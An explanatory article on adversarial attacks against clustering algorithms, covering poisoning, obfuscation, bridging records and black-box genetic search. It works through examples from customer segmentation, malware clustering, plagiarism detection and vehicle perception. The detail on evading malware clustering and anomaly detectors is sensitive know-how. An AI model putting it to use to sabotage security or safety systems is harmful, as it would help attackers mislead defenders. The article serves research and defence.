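# Security risks of clustering in customer segmentation, disease subtyping, industrial monitoring and vehicle perception

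## What is clustering, and what could an attacker want from it?

Clustering sorts records into groups by similarity. The records can be customers, patients, machine readings or points in a laser scan. Plant, Bauer and Böhm (2026), in *Clustering High-dimensional Data*, describe the task as automatically detecting a natural grouping in a set of objects. Unlike classification, which learns from examples that people have already labelled, clustering works without labels.

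Businesses, hospitals, factories and vehicles act on the groups that clustering produces, which gives some people a reason to tamper with those groups. Research on such tampering is fairly new. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Ariu and colleagues, 2013) traces it to Dutrisac and Skillicorn, who pointed out in 2008 that an attacker can hide a few well-placed records at the edge of a cluster. Biggio and colleagues then wrote the first general model of an attacker who targets clustering.

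### From a customer table to a coupon

An imaginary online shop has seven customers. It records two facts, or "features", about each one: how many orders they placed in the past year and how much they spent on an average order.

| Customer | Orders | Average order | Group | Name for the group | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | $20 | 1 | Occasional buyers | 20% coupon |
| Ben | 3 | $30 | 1 | Occasional buyers | 20% coupon |
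| Cleo | 4 | $10 | 1 | Occasional buyers | 20% coupon |
| Dan | 10 | $80 | 2 | Regulars | Free delivery, no coupon |
| Ela | 11 | $100 | 2 | Regulars | Free delivery, no coupon |
| Finn | 12 | $90 | 2 | Regulars | Free delivery, no coupon |
| Gita | 7 | $60 | 2 | Regulars | Free delivery, no coupon |

An analyst plots each customer as a point on a chart, using the two features as coordinates, so that similar customers lie close together. With spending measured in tens of dollars, Ana is at (2, 2) and Ela is at (11, 10). The choice of units affects which customers count as similar. If the analyst had used single dollars, differences in spending would have far outweighed differences in the number of orders.

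The clustering algorithm fills in only the "Group" column, and the group numbers are arbitrary. Someone in marketing sees that group 1 places few, small orders and calls its members occasional buyers. Software then sends the coupons. Nobody checks whether Gita is really a regular, because there is no correct answer to check against. If a later run puts her in the other group, her label and coupon change automatically.

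### How the algorithms form groups

With k-means, probably the best-known clustering algorithm, the analyst has to choose how many groups to find, in this case two. According to *Clustering*, a chapter in the manual of the popular free programming library scikit-learn, the algorithm starts by picking initial centroids. A centroid is the average of the records in a cluster. The algorithm then assigns every record to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of the records assigned to it, and repeats those two steps until the centroids barely move.

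Suppose the run starts badly, with Ana and Cleo as the two centroids. In the first pass only Ben joins Ana, since everyone else is closer to Cleo. The centroids move to (2.5, 2.5) and (8.8, 6.8). Cleo is now much closer to the first centroid and switches groups, so the centroids move to (3, 2) and (10, 8.25). Another pass changes nothing, and the run ends with the groups in the table. Each step lowers the sum of squared distances between records and their centroids, but the process can still get stuck at a mediocre answer. According to scikit-learn, the result depends heavily on the starting centroids, so people often run the algorithm several times.

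Single-linkage hierarchical clustering starts with each customer in a separate group and builds a tree by repeatedly joining the two closest groups. The distance between two groups is the distance between their two closest members. Ana joins Ben and Ela joins Finn, both at a distance of 1.4. Cleo and Dan join their neighbours at 2.2, and Gita joins Dan's group at 3.6. The last join, at 5, links the two remaining groups through Ben and Gita. Cutting the tree at any distance between 3.6 and 5 gives the same two groups as k-means. But the gap between the groups depends only on Ben and Gita, so an attacker can close it by placing records between them. This attack is called bridging.

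DBSCAN treats clusters as crowded regions separated by emptier space. The analyst sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. A record with at least that many neighbours inside the radius is a "core" record, and core records within the radius of one another belong to the same cluster. A non-core record within the radius of a core record joins the edge of that cluster. All other records are outliers and belong to no cluster.

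Gita's classification depends heavily on the radius. If a core record needs two neighbours, she is an outlier at a radius of 2.5. At 4, Dan becomes her neighbour and she joins the edge of the regulars' cluster. At 5.5, Dan and Ben are both her neighbours, so she becomes a core record, which merges all seven customers into one cluster.

These three methods work poorly on raw images, where distance between pixels says little about what a picture shows. Plant and colleagues ran k-means on photographs of traffic signs with about 3,000 pixels each. The groups matched the real sign types with a score of only 0.28, on a scale where 1 is perfect (the score is NMI, explained below). Deep clustering first uses a neural network to find a better description of each image. One common version works like this:

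1. An autoencoder learns to squeeze each image into a short list of numbers, typically ten to a hundred, and to rebuild the image from that list.
2. k-means groups the short lists. On the traffic signs this raised the score to 0.56.
3. Further training pulls each image's list closer to the centroid of its cluster, which sharpens the groups.

The third step can collapse the clusters. With DEC, a method that drops the rebuilding task at this stage, every rebuilt image looked like the average of its group. DEC scored 0.58, while DeepECT, which grows a tree of clusters gradually, scored 0.80.

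Newer "contrastive" methods make two altered copies of each image, for instance with different colours. The network is trained to represent copies of the same image similarly and different images differently, while a separate part of it learns the clusters. The trained network outputs a probability for each cluster, and the image is assigned to the most probable one (Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra, 2022, *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*).

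### Distance as an alarm

Clustering is sometimes used to find records that fit no group. An anomaly detector flags records that lie far from the groups it has learned as normal. The simplest version measures the distance from a new record to its nearest centroid and raises an alarm if that distance exceeds a threshold.

In the shop, Gita lies farthest from her centroid, at 3.75, so a threshold of 5 would flag none of the seven customers. It would flag an account with 20 orders averaging $150, which would lie 12.1 from the regulars' centroid. DBSCAN's outlier rule is a yes-or-no version of the same idea. More elaborate detectors adjust for the spread of the data in each direction, so a deviation counts for more where records normally vary little. Chhabra and colleagues tested a detector that computes this adjusted distance from a neural network's description of each image and applies a threshold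 to it.

All of these detectors learn what is normal from data, so someone who supplies part of that data can influence what counts as far from normal.

### Two scores for comparing groupings

Suppose next month's run moves Gita to the occasional buyers and leaves the other six customers where they were. Researchers usually measure the size of such a change with one of two scores, and most attack results in this field are reported using them.

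The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares two groupings pair by pair. The groupings agree on a pair of customers if both put the two together or both keep them apart. Seven customers make 21 pairs, and Gita's move changes her relation to all six others, so the groupings before and after it agree on 15 of the 21 pairs, or 0.71. This overstates their similarity, because random groupings also agree on many pairs. ARI subtracts the agreement expected by chance and rescales the rest, so that identical groupings score 1 and random ones score about 0. On this scale, the groupings before and after Gita's move score 0.42.

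Normalized mutual information (NMI) measures how much one grouping tells you about the other. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) explains this as how much less information it takes to send someone the first grouping if they already have the second. The usual version divides that saving by the average information content of the two groupings, so identical groupings again score 1. Gita's move scores 0.53.

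NMI has no correction for chance, so random groupings usually score above 0, although people often read a score of 0 as "no better than chance". Jerdee and colleagues give the extreme case of an algorithm that puts every object in a group of its own. This grouping contains no information about the truth, yet its mutual information with the truth is as high as it can be. For the seven customers, it gets an NMI of 0.52 after normalization, practically the same as for moving Gita alone, and an ARI of 0. The problem shrinks with large datasets, and according to scikit-learn it is safe to ignore with more than a thousand records and fewer than ten clusters.

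ARI has a different weakness. Fränti (2026) notes in *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* that ARI mainly reflects the biggest clusters when cluster sizes are uneven, so an attack could wreck a small cluster and barely change the score. NMI can also be misleadingly high. In one of Fränti's examples, it was 0.96 although 18 of 100 clusters were in the wrong place. When assessing an attack, it therefore helps to know which records changed clusters as well as how far the score fell.

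### Why damage is hard to notice

Both scores compare a grouping with a second one. In laboratory tests the second is usually the correct grouping, but according to the scikit-learn documentation the true classes are "almost never available in practice". When a spam filter fails, users see spam and complain, but a shop has no list of its true regulars, so a customer in the wrong segment looks like any other customer.

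Analysts can still use internal scores, which measure how compact and well separated the groups are and need no correct answers. The silhouette score, for example, compares each record's distance to its own group with its distance to the next nearest group. As Fränti points out, an analyst can optimize such a score without knowing whether the algorithm found the right structure, or whether a right structure exists at all.

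A tampered grouping can even score better on the algorithm's own measure than the grouping it replaces. Suppose someone opens an account at the shop, places 20 orders averaging $150 and returns the goods. The shop reruns k-means on eight records instead of seven. The new account joins the regulars and moves their centroid from (10, 8.25) to (12, 9.6). Gita is now 6.2 away from it and only 5.7 away from the occasional buyers' centroid, so she switches groups, although her own record hasn't changed. The sum of squared distances, which k-means is designed to reduce, is about 120 with Gita among the occasional buyers and would be 143 if she had stayed a regular.

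Even an analyst who noticed Gita's move might not suspect an attack, because clusters can also change for innocent reasons. k-means can give different groups from different starting points. DBSCAN can place fringe records differently if the data arrive in a different order. According to *Average Sensitivity of Hierarchical k-Median Clustering* (2025), any change in the data points may drastically change a hierarchical clustering.

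Even testing against known correct answers can fail to reveal the damage. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) added a small pattern to a small share of the unlabelled images used to train contrastive models. The pattern remained in both altered copies of each image, so the models learned it as a meaningful feature and tied it to particular clusters. The models still clustered clean images well enough to pass standard evaluation. Adding the pattern to new images badly distorted their cluster assignments, though the severity varied by dataset.

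### The attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy

Biggio and colleagues describe an attacker under four headings, and most later work on clustering attacks fits under them.

**Goal.** A targeted attack aims at particular records. For example, Dan wants the coupon and doesn't care what happens to Finn. An indiscriminate attack may change the group of any record, as when a competitor wants to make the shop's segments useless. The model also distinguishes three kinds of harm. An integrity violation regroups chosen records and leaves the rest nearly unchanged. An availability violation spoils the clustering as a whole, and a privacy violation extracts information about the people in the data.

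An attacker may know the data, the features, the algorithm and its settings, or only some of these. An attacker who cannot see the real data may be able to collect similar records from the same source. Biggio and colleagues assumed in their experiments that the attacker knows everything, so their results describe a worst case. An ordinary customer would know far less.

An attacker's **capability**, or attack budget, is how many records they can add or alter, and by how much they can alter them. Biggio and colleagues let the attacker add records. *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo, 2020) lets the attacker alter existing records instead, and limits both the change to any single value and the number of values changed. Practical needs also limit what an attacker can change, since malicious software must still work after its author disguises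 it, and Dan must still buy what he needs.

**Strategy.** Once the other three are fixed, choosing a strategy is an optimization problem. The attacker picks the change that best serves the goal within the budget, averaging over anything they are unsure about.

Two attacks follow from this model. *Poisoning* adds or alters records so that the fitted groups themselves change. Given the original data D and a clustering algorithm f, the attacker chooses records A to make the distance between f(D) and f(D ∪ A) as large as possible, counting only the original records. The distance grows with the number of pairs of original records that are together in one grouping and apart in the other. The fake account in the shop changed six of these pairs with a single record.

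In *obfuscation*, the attacker alters chosen records so that the algorithm puts them in the wrong group, while the other groups stay much the same. The attacker first chooses the grouping they want, then makes f(D ∪ A) as close to it as possible without moving any of their own records by more than a set distance.

Biggio and colleagues tried obfuscation on images of handwritten digits, with 330 images each of 0, 1 and 6, and 100 images of 3 to hide among the sixes. They moved each 3 part of the way towards the most similar 6 and ran single-linkage clustering. With a moderate limit on the changes, the algorithm returned three clusters and grouped the threes with the sixes. The altered images still looked a lot like threes to a human eye. Larger changes worked less well because some altered threes had been linking the others to the sixes, and moving them further across broke the link.

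The 2013 paper treats poisoning as indiscriminate and obfuscation as targeted, but other combinations are possible. For example, someone who opened the fake account to move Gita would be carrying out a targeted poisoning attack.

### Refitted clustering and frozen models

Biggio and colleagues assume that clustering has no separate test phase, so an attacker can act only through the data being clustered. That is true of refitted clustering, which computes the groups afresh on each new dataset, so one record can affect the groups of others. Spill-over occurs when a record that nobody altered changes group, as Gita did.

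With a frozen model, the shop fits the clusters once, stores the centroids (3, 2) and (10, 8.25), and assigns each new record to the nearer one. The account with 20 orders becomes a regular, and Gita stays in her group. Dan could still join the occasional buyers and get his coupon by keeping six orders averaging $50 on this account and placing the rest through another. So a frozen model still allows obfuscation, but it blocks poisoning until the next refit.

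The same choice affects anomaly detection. The 20-order account is 12.1 from the regulars' frozen centroid. Refitting with the account included reduces the distance to 8.1, because the account pulls the centroid towards itself and Gita leaves the group.

Some algorithms leave operators less choice about whether to refit. scikit-learn separates methods that can assign new records, such as k-means, from methods not designed for unseen data, such as DBSCAN and single linkage, which people normally rerun. Deep clustering models tend not to be refitted. Chhabra and colleagues note that operators deploy these models frozen, so attacks that rely on refitting don't carry over. The researchers instead altered the individual images submitted to the finished model.

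Freezing a model doesn't undo anything that happened before the freeze. The backdoor that Zhou and colleagues planted got in through the training data and stayed in the finished model. Frozen models also go out of date as customers and machines change, so many operators will refit on a schedule, and each refit gives an attacker another chance to poison the data.

### Four uses and their possible attackers

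In customer segmentation, retailers, banks and phone companies group customers by what they buy and how they behave. A customer's segment can determine which offers, prices or advertisements they see.

**Disease subtyping.** Medical researchers group patients by gene activity, laboratory values or symptoms to try to split one diagnosis into subtypes. A patient's subtype can determine which clinical trial they may join or which treatment a doctor tries first.

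**Industrial monitoring.** A factory can group temperature, vibration or flow readings from normal operation and raise an alarm when new readings fall far outside those groups. An operator then decides whether to inspect the machine or stop it.

**Vehicle perception.** A vehicle's laser scanner (LiDAR) measures a point cloud, the set of three-dimensional points around the vehicle. Some systems group points that are close together into objects, which the vehicle brakes for or steers around. If two pedestrians merge into one group, or a group disappears, the vehicle plans its path around the wrong obstacles.

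The table below applies the attacker model to each use. It lists plausible motives and typical arrangements, and individual systems vary.

| Use | Who can touch the data | What they might gain | Are the groups refitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer segmentation | Customers, operators of fake accounts, competitors, staff | A discount or better terms; a rival's wasted marketing budget | Usually on a schedule, with a frozen model in between |
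| Disease subtyping | Hospitals and laboratories that contribute records, staff with database access, intruders | Entry to a trial, a larger market for a drug, a spoiled study | Refitted during research; usually frozen before use on individual patients |
| Industrial monitoring | Insiders, suppliers with access to sensors, intruders on the plant's network | Cover for sabotage, theft or worn equipment; a shutdown through false alarms | Often frozen, with periodic retraining on recent data |
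| Vehicle perception | Anyone near the road who can place an object or aim a laser at the scanner | A collision, a sudden stop, a blocked road | Refitted on every scan where software clusters the points directly; frozen where a trained network detects the objects |

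## How few altered records can change the groups?

One altered record can be enough to change the groups, as with the fake account in the imaginary shop. How often one is enough depends on the algorithm, the size and spacing of the clusters, and how the analyst chooses the number of clusters. An attacker who can alter only a few records can place one far from all the others, move one from one cluster into another, or fill the gap between two clusters.

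### An extreme record

Suppose a shop has six customers who spend $1, $2, $3, $9, $10 and $11 a month, and it uses k-means to sort them into two clusters. The best grouping has centroids at $2 and $10, so the dividing line is at $6. The squared error, which is the sum of squared distances to the centroids, is 4.

Suppose an attacker adds a false customer who spends x dollars. If the six real customers stay in their two groups, the false one joins the high spenders and the squared error becomes 4 + 0.75(x − 10)². If the false customer instead gets its own cluster and the real customers all share the other, the squared error is 100 for any x. The two errors are equal when x is about 21.3. Above that, the best grouping puts the $1 customer and the $11 customer in the same segment.

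k-means doesn't always find the best grouping, and here that helps the shop. If the run starts from last month's centroids, the real customers stay where they were until x passes 34. But analysts usually try many random starts and keep the result with the lowest error, and that habit lets the attack work from 21.3 upwards. A spending cap of $20 would stop a single false record, but two false customers at $19 each would still merge the groups.

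Statisticians describe this weakness with the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far off. It is zero for an average, because one large enough value can move the average any distance, and one half for a median. *Robustness properties of k means and trimmed k means* (García-Escudero and Gordaliza, 1999) showed that k-means has the same weakness as the average, and that replacing squared distance with a penalty that grows more slowly doesn't remove it. In the shop, using plain distances instead of squared ones raises the attacker's threshold from $21.3 to $30. *Robustness and Outliers*, by García-Escudero, Gordaliza and colleagues, puts the breakdown point of k-means at zero for every dataset.

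Asking for three clusters instead of two would have put the false customer in its own cluster and left the real groups unchanged. But the analyst has to know that the extra cluster is needed, and the number of segments is often a business decision. Stray records scattered in many directions would also require many extra clusters.

No algorithm can guarantee protection for the smallest real cluster if an attacker adds an equally large, tight bunch of false records, because the false records warrant a centroid at least as much as the real ones do. García-Escudero and colleagues conclude that the breakdown point can't exceed the smallest cluster's share of the data, even for methods that discard outliers. A segment containing 2% of customers therefore has no guaranteed protection against an attacker who controls a similar number of accounts.

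*Lloyd's method*, the usual procedure for k-means, makes as few grouping errors as any method can when the data are well behaved. But outliers chosen by an adversary can severely compromise it, according to *Adversarially robust clustering with optimality guarantees* (2023).

### A record with an ordinary value

Spill-over can happen without a record that might attract attention, such as a customer who spends ten times as much as anyone else. In a group of fourteen customers, for example, two might spend nothing, two $5 and ten $9. With two clusters, the $5 customers belong with those who spend nothing, because that grouping has a squared error of 25, compared with 26.67 if they are grouped with the $9 customers.

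One of the $5 customers now raises their spending to $9, an amount that ten others already spend. The other still spends $5, but the best grouping now puts them with the $9 customers, because this gives a total squared distance to the group centroids of 14.67, against 16.67 if they stay with the $0 customers. Together, the two $5 customers had raised the low group's centroid towards $5, and the remaining one doesn't raise it enough to stay in that group.

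The attack needed few altered records because the two groupings had almost the same error. Ackerman, Ben-David and colleagues (2013) point out in *Clustering Oligarchies* that a single record can radically change a k-means result when very different groupings have nearly the same error. The result again depends on the starting point too, because a run that starts from last month's centroids would leave the remaining $5 customer with the $0 customers.

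Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019), in *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, proved that spill-over is possible in k-means when a straight boundary separates the clusters. Their proof takes a record x on the side of cluster 1 that faces cluster 2 and moves it exactly onto the centroid of cluster 2, where it can't look like an outlier and doesn't shift that centroid. If cluster 1 had n records, its centroid c₁ moves away from cluster 2 by (x − c₁)/(n − 1). The boundary shifts in the same direction, so an unaltered record that was just inside cluster 1 may now fall in cluster 2.

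Spill-over requires a record on the same side of c₁ as x was, and the boundary must move far enough to pass it. The theorem therefore states only that spill-over records "may exist". In the shop, the boundary moves from $5.75 to $5.33, which doesn't reach the remaining $5 customer. That customer changes groups only because a different grouping has become the best one overall, so spill-over can also happen when the theorem's condition isn't met.

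By this formula, if a cluster has 1,001 customers, removing one who spends $5 more than the average moves the centroid by half a cent. In a cluster this large, altering one record can regroup only customers who were already almost exactly on the boundary, unless two quite different groupings fit the data almost equally well.

Chhabra and colleagues then tested the attack on pairs of clusters. Their program picks the record in one cluster nearest to the other cluster's centroid, tries many changes to it, reruns the clustering after each one and keeps the change that disturbs the grouping most. To keep the altered record from looking suspicious, they scored how unusual each record was and required at least a tenth of the dataset to be as unusual or more so.

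| Data | Algorithm | Records in the two clusters | Records that switched, including the altered one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit images, 4 to 1 | Ward's | 363 | 24 |
| Small digit images, 9 to 8 | Ward's | 354 | 21 |
| Larger digit images, 4 to 1 | Ward's | 400 | 11 |
| Larger digit images, 3 to 2 | Ward's | 400 | 2 |
| Wheat kernels, two varieties | k-means | 140 | 2 |
| Hand postures, two types | k-means | 400 | 5 |

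Ward's method is a hierarchical algorithm that at each step joins the two groups whose union raises the squared error least. It can't undo a join, which is probably why altering one image could also move 23 others to a different group. The attack on k-means moved one unaltered wheat kernel record and four unaltered hand posture records. Each row describes a single successful attack, so the table doesn't show how often such attacks fail.

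The claim that nobody would notice the altered record also depends on how records are checked. For data with many features, the researchers scored each feature separately and took the worst score. García-Escudero and colleagues warn that this kind of check misses records that lie between clusters but look normal on every feature. A check that considers the features together might catch some of the records that passed the researchers' check.

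### Records in the gap

In single-linkage clustering, one false record can merge two groups. Suppose one group of customers spends up to $3, the next group starts at $7, and the analyst cuts the tree at a distance of $2.50. The groups stay separate because the $4 gap is larger than the cut distance. A false customer who spends $5 is only $2 from each group, so all three join into one cluster. A $9 gap would take three false customers. The number needed does not depend on the size of the groups, so the same $5 record could join two groups of a million customers each. k-means would instead put the false customer in one of the two groups.

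Biggio and colleagues turned bridging into an automatic attack in their 2013 study. They measured damage as ‖YYᵀ − Y′Y′ᵀ‖, where Y is a table with a row for each original record, a column for each cluster and a 1 to mark membership, and Y′ is the same table after the attack. Multiplying Y by its transpose gives a table of pairs, with a 1 wherever two records share a cluster. Subtracting one table of pairs from the other leaves only the pairs that the attack joined or separated. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each pair appears twice, so Gita's move in the shop, which changed six pairs, scores √12, or about 3.5.

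The attack looks for the false record that raises this score most. Trying every possible record would take far too long, so the researchers used the tree itself:

1. Cut the tree into its k clusters. This severs k − 1 links, each between the two closest records of neighbouring groups.
2. Take the midpoint of each severed link as a candidate record.
3. Add the candidate that does the most damage, recompute the clusters and start again.

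A faster version skips the repeated clustering and assumes that each candidate will merge the two groups beside it. Another version also raises a candidate's score if it forms part of a bridge that needs several records, so the attack can target large clusters that are further apart.

The researchers tried the attack on malicious software, which security companies cluster to write detection rules for whole families at once. Each run used 475 samples described by six features of their web traffic, such as the number of requests and the average length of the addresses. The samples initially formed about nine clusters, and the attacker could add up to 25 samples, or 5% of the data. With 25 added samples, the most effective version of the attack reached a *split score* of 2.76, meaning that the members of an original cluster ended up in 2.76 clusters on average. The total number of clusters rose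 to between 20 and 25. (The paper's formula defines the split score as a maximum, but its figures are consistent only with an average.)

The attack needed far less added data on a set of 990 images of the digits 0, 1 and 6. Adding about two images, or 0.2% of the data, raised the number of clusters from 3 to 100, the most the experiment allowed. With 1% added, the split score was about 34.

The attack was designed to join clusters, but it mainly broke them up. After each addition, the researchers gave the algorithm the new cut that came closest to the original grouping. To keep two bridged clusters apart, the cut has to fall below the short links in the bridge, and a lower cut also severs links inside the clusters. This probably affects the digits most because images with 784 pixels tend to lie at similar distances from one another. There was hardly any mixing of different digits within the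 fragments. An analyst would get too many groups to be useful, but could put most of them back together by looking at the images.

These tests assumed an attacker with complete knowledge of the system. They also helped the algorithm by choosing the cut that came closest to the untampered grouping, which no real analyst would know. Biggio and colleagues therefore regard the measured damage as a minimum for this attack. Randomly placed records had no effect on the malware or digit groupings, because the algorithm put each one in a cluster of its own. Fake accounts created without knowledge of the customer data might be just as harmless to this kind of clustering.

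### Bridges made of working software

An attacker can easily calculate a midpoint but may not be able to build a real program that matches it. Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014) addressed this problem in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* using Malheur, an open-source tool that runs malware in a monitored environment and clusters it by behavior. Their attack only adds actions to a real malware sample, so the original malicious code keeps working. An attacker could deliver such samples through public malware-analysis services, which accept files from anyone and pass them to security researchers.

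The researchers used half of the main dataset's 3,131 samples to set the cutoff distance and attacked the clustering of the other half. Roughly 30 attack samples, 2% of the data, cut the number of clusters from 40 to 5. At 5%, all the malware was in one cluster. Here the cutoff stayed fixed, so the attack samples bridged clusters and merged them instead of breaking them up.

The attack did less well on 657 newer samples from five malware families. Adding actions often couldn't produce a program close enough to both clusters, and at some point further samples did no more damage. The damage score still reached 250 on the 329 samples under attack, which corresponds to about 31,000 changed pairs out of 54,000. Biggio and colleagues describe the score as 250 changed pairs, but their formula takes a square root.

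This attacker again knew everything, including the cutoff distance. An attacker who had to estimate the cutoff could guess low and place the bridge samples closer together, but would need more of them. Adding samples at random had no effect on the clustering of either dataset.

DBSCAN has the same weakness, because it also forms clusters by following chains of neighbours. In *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit*, Crussell and Kegelmeyer (2015) attacked AnDarwin, a tool that had collected 265,000 Android apps from 17 markets to look for plagiarism. AnDarwin clusters apps with very similar code, so if a cluster contains apps by different developers, at least one of them has probably copied.

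An attacker who wants to discredit a plagiarism detector can merge unrelated clusters, which produces false accusations. The people running the detector then either waste time on the accusations or stop trusting the tool. Crussell and Kegelmeyer call this a confidence attack, and they found that even a small number of merges greatly reduced the detector's accuracy.

The cost of a merge follows from the way AnDarwin compares apps. It treats each app as a set of features and divides the number of features two apps share by the number that appear in either. Apps count as neighbours if the result is at least a threshold T. To get from one app to another that is equally large and shares nothing with it, the attacker builds a chain of intermediate apps and swaps a fraction of the features at each step. Swapping a fraction f leaves a similarity of (1 − f)/(1 + f), so the largest permitted step is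 f = (1 − T)/(1 + T). The chain needs 1/f steps and one fewer added app than steps, which gives

(1 + T)/(1 − T) − 1.

With T at 0.5, two added apps are enough. At 0.8 it takes eight, and at 0.9 it takes eighteen.

The defender can also require more neighbours before an app counts as a core record. *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit, Supplementary Material* accounts for this by replacing T in its formula with a higher value, since the apps in the bridge must now be close to several others. For T = 0.8, requiring five neighbours raises the number of apps the attacker needs from 8 to 17, plus at most 10 more to anchor the two ends. Stricter settings therefore make merges harder, but they also cause the tool to miss real plagiarism.

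The test data contained 1,394 apps in 273 clusters, and the researchers tracked the damage from adding up to about 1,200 more apps. Joining two chosen clusters takes few records, but merging many clusters could take nearly as many false apps as real ones. ARI fell much more sharply than two other common scores, homogeneity and adjusted mutual information, so a defender watching only those two could underestimate the attack.

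### When a small group of false records fails

Biggio and colleagues suspected that algorithms based on averages, such as k-means, would resist poisoning better than single linkage. This is compatible with a breakdown point of zero, because a breakdown point allows records at any distance, while a real system often limits values. For example, a monthly spend can have a cap, and a sensor has a maximum reading.

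Ackerman and colleagues studied this bounded case by asking which algorithms let a small set of records radically change a clustering, even when the clusters are easy to tell apart. They call such a set an *oligarchy*. They measured separation by a factor α, where any two records in different clusters are more than α times as far apart as any two records in the same cluster. A clustering is balanced if no cluster holds much more than an equal share of the records.

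For k-means with random starting centroids, part of the proof shows when false records cannot change the groups. False records can shift a cluster's centroid by at most the ratio of false to real records in the cluster, multiplied by the full range of the data. If the clusters are far enough apart, the shifted boundary never reaches a real record. Suppose the widest cluster spans a tenth of the range and α is 5. A run that starts with one centroid in each cluster then recovers the original groups exactly, as long as every cluster has at least five real members for each false record in the whole dataset. In such a run, a hundred false records could not change clusters of 500 real records, whatever values the attacker chose within the range.

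However, random starts seldom put one centroid in each cluster. For a 95% guarantee, the theorem requires about 550 runs with five equal clusters and about 81,000 with ten. Fewer runs may be enough in practice, but analysts often make only a handful. They also keep the run with the lowest squared error, which may not be the one that recovered the original groups.

Ackerman and colleagues therefore also derived a bound for the grouping with the lowest error. For k-means, the share of pairs of real records whose relation changes is at most

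(8/α²)(1 + 4r/s²) + 2kβ²,

where r is the number of false records per real record, s is the width of the widest cluster as a fraction of the range, k is the number of clusters and β is the largest cluster's share of the real records. Better separation and fewer false records both shrink the first part. The second part doesn't depend on the attacker at all, and with equal clusters it comes to 2/k.

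This makes the guarantee weaker than it looks. With two clusters, 2/k equals 1, so the bound rules out nothing. With twenty clusters, it is 0.1, which rules out a collapse into one giant cluster because that would change 95% of the pairs. But randomly reshuffling all the records into twenty equal groups would change slightly under 10% of the pairs, so the bound allows it. The measure does not correct for chance, as ARI was designed to do. The exact recovery result is better evidence that k-means can withstand altered records, at least when the starting centroids are good.

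Linkage algorithms have no such protection. If the analyst asks for k clusters, k − 1 false records can be enough to merge all the real records into one cluster, however many there are and however clearly they separate. The attacker places the false records far from the real data and from one another, so that each forms its own cluster and only one is left for the real data. For a shop with five segments, that means four fake accounts. The result covers single, average and complete linkage, so choosing a linkage rule that makes clusters harder to bridge doesn't remove the problem. The attack works only if the permitted range has room for the false records and the analyst asks for a fixed number of clusters instead of cutting the tree at a fixed distance.

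k-means can fail in the same way if it starts from the wrong place. One common recipe picks each new starting centroid as far as possible from those already chosen, which leads it straight to the false records. Ackerman and colleagues proved that this version permits oligarchies, while the version with random starts resists them on well-separated data. The default in scikit-learn lies between the two, since it chooses starting points at random but favours distant ones, and neither theorem covers it.

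Groups in customer data are seldom equal in size or as distinct as the theorems require. Hennig (2008), in *Dissolution point and isolation robustness*, argues that robustness depends on the individual cluster as well as on the method and the dataset. He measures it by adding records and checking how closely each original cluster resembles its nearest match in the new grouping. For example, a shop might have four large segments that no plausible number of fake accounts could disturb, and a fifth with 30 customers that a few dozen fake accounts could take over.

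## Can an attack work without knowledge of the algorithm?

An attacker who doesn't know the algorithm can still find damaging changes by trial and error, as long as they can submit data and see the resulting clusters. This is called a black-box attack, and few researchers have studied it. *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023), a review, found ten papers on attacking clustering and classed only one as black-box. Five covered what it calls grey-box attacks, where the attacker can see which clusters some records end up in. Researchers often call these attacks black-box too. In most of the attacks below, the attacker doesn't know the algorithm but has the whole dataset.

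### Searching by trial and error

An attacker who knows that a shop uses single linkage can calculate where to put a bridging record. Without that knowledge, they have to try a change, look at the new groups and try again. The groups are little help in choosing the next change, because small changes to a record often have no effect until one of them moves several records between groups. Genetic algorithms suit this problem because they need only a score for each attempt. They keep a collection of attempts, combine the better ones and add random changes.

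Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019), in *Strong Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Unsupervised Machine Learning Models*, built an early attack that works without knowledge of the algorithm. They assume that the clustering model is offered as an online service and that its training data is public, so the attacker already has the data. They demonstrated the attack on 5,000 artificial points in two clusters. The program picked the 50 points in one cluster closest to the other, then searched for a single amount to add to all their coordinates. After 22 rounds it found an amount that moved the 50 points into the other cluster. The damage score in the paper corresponds to 54 points changing clusters, so four unaltered points apparently switched too.

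Cinà and colleagues let the attacker change each value by a different amount. Their program looks for a *mask* ε, a table of the same shape as the dataset X that holds the amount to add to each value. The best mask is the one that minimizes

φ(C(X), C(X + ε)) + λ‖ε‖₀‖ε‖∞.

Here C is the clustering algorithm, which the attacker can run but not inspect. The first term, φ, measures how well the groups before and after the change agree. The researchers used adjusted mutual information (AMI), a measure similar to NMI that corrects for chance, as ARI does. The second term is a penalty equal to the number of changed values, ‖ε‖₀, times the largest single change, ‖ε‖∞, weighted by λ. The attacker decides in advance which records to alter and sets a limit δ on the change to any value.

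The penalty had little weight in the main tests. On clothing images, for example, no value could change by more than 1, so the penalty could not exceed 1/255, or about 0.004. A penalty that small only affects the choice between masks that do nearly the same damage.

The search starts with one random mask and makes one new mask per round. Each round uses one query, in which the attacker submits the whole altered dataset and gets back everyone's group.

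1. *Choice.* The program picks one earlier mask at random, with a probability proportional to e^(−l), where l is the mask's value in the formula above.
2. *Crossover.* In 85% of rounds, the program combines the chosen mask with the most recent one. It goes through the recent mask and replaces each entry, again with a probability of 85%, with the matching entry from the chosen mask. In the other rounds it keeps the recent mask as it is.
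3. *Mutation.* Each entry that the attacker may change has a 5% chance of receiving a random addition, and the program trims anything that exceeds δ. Each entry also has a 0.1% chance of going back to zero, which keeps the number of changes down.

The program adds the new mask to the collection, and after 110 rounds the attacker uses the best one. Cinà and colleagues proved that the search finds the best permitted mask with probability 1 if it runs forever, because mutation can produce any permitted mask and the program never discards one. The proof doesn't show how good the result is after 110 rounds.

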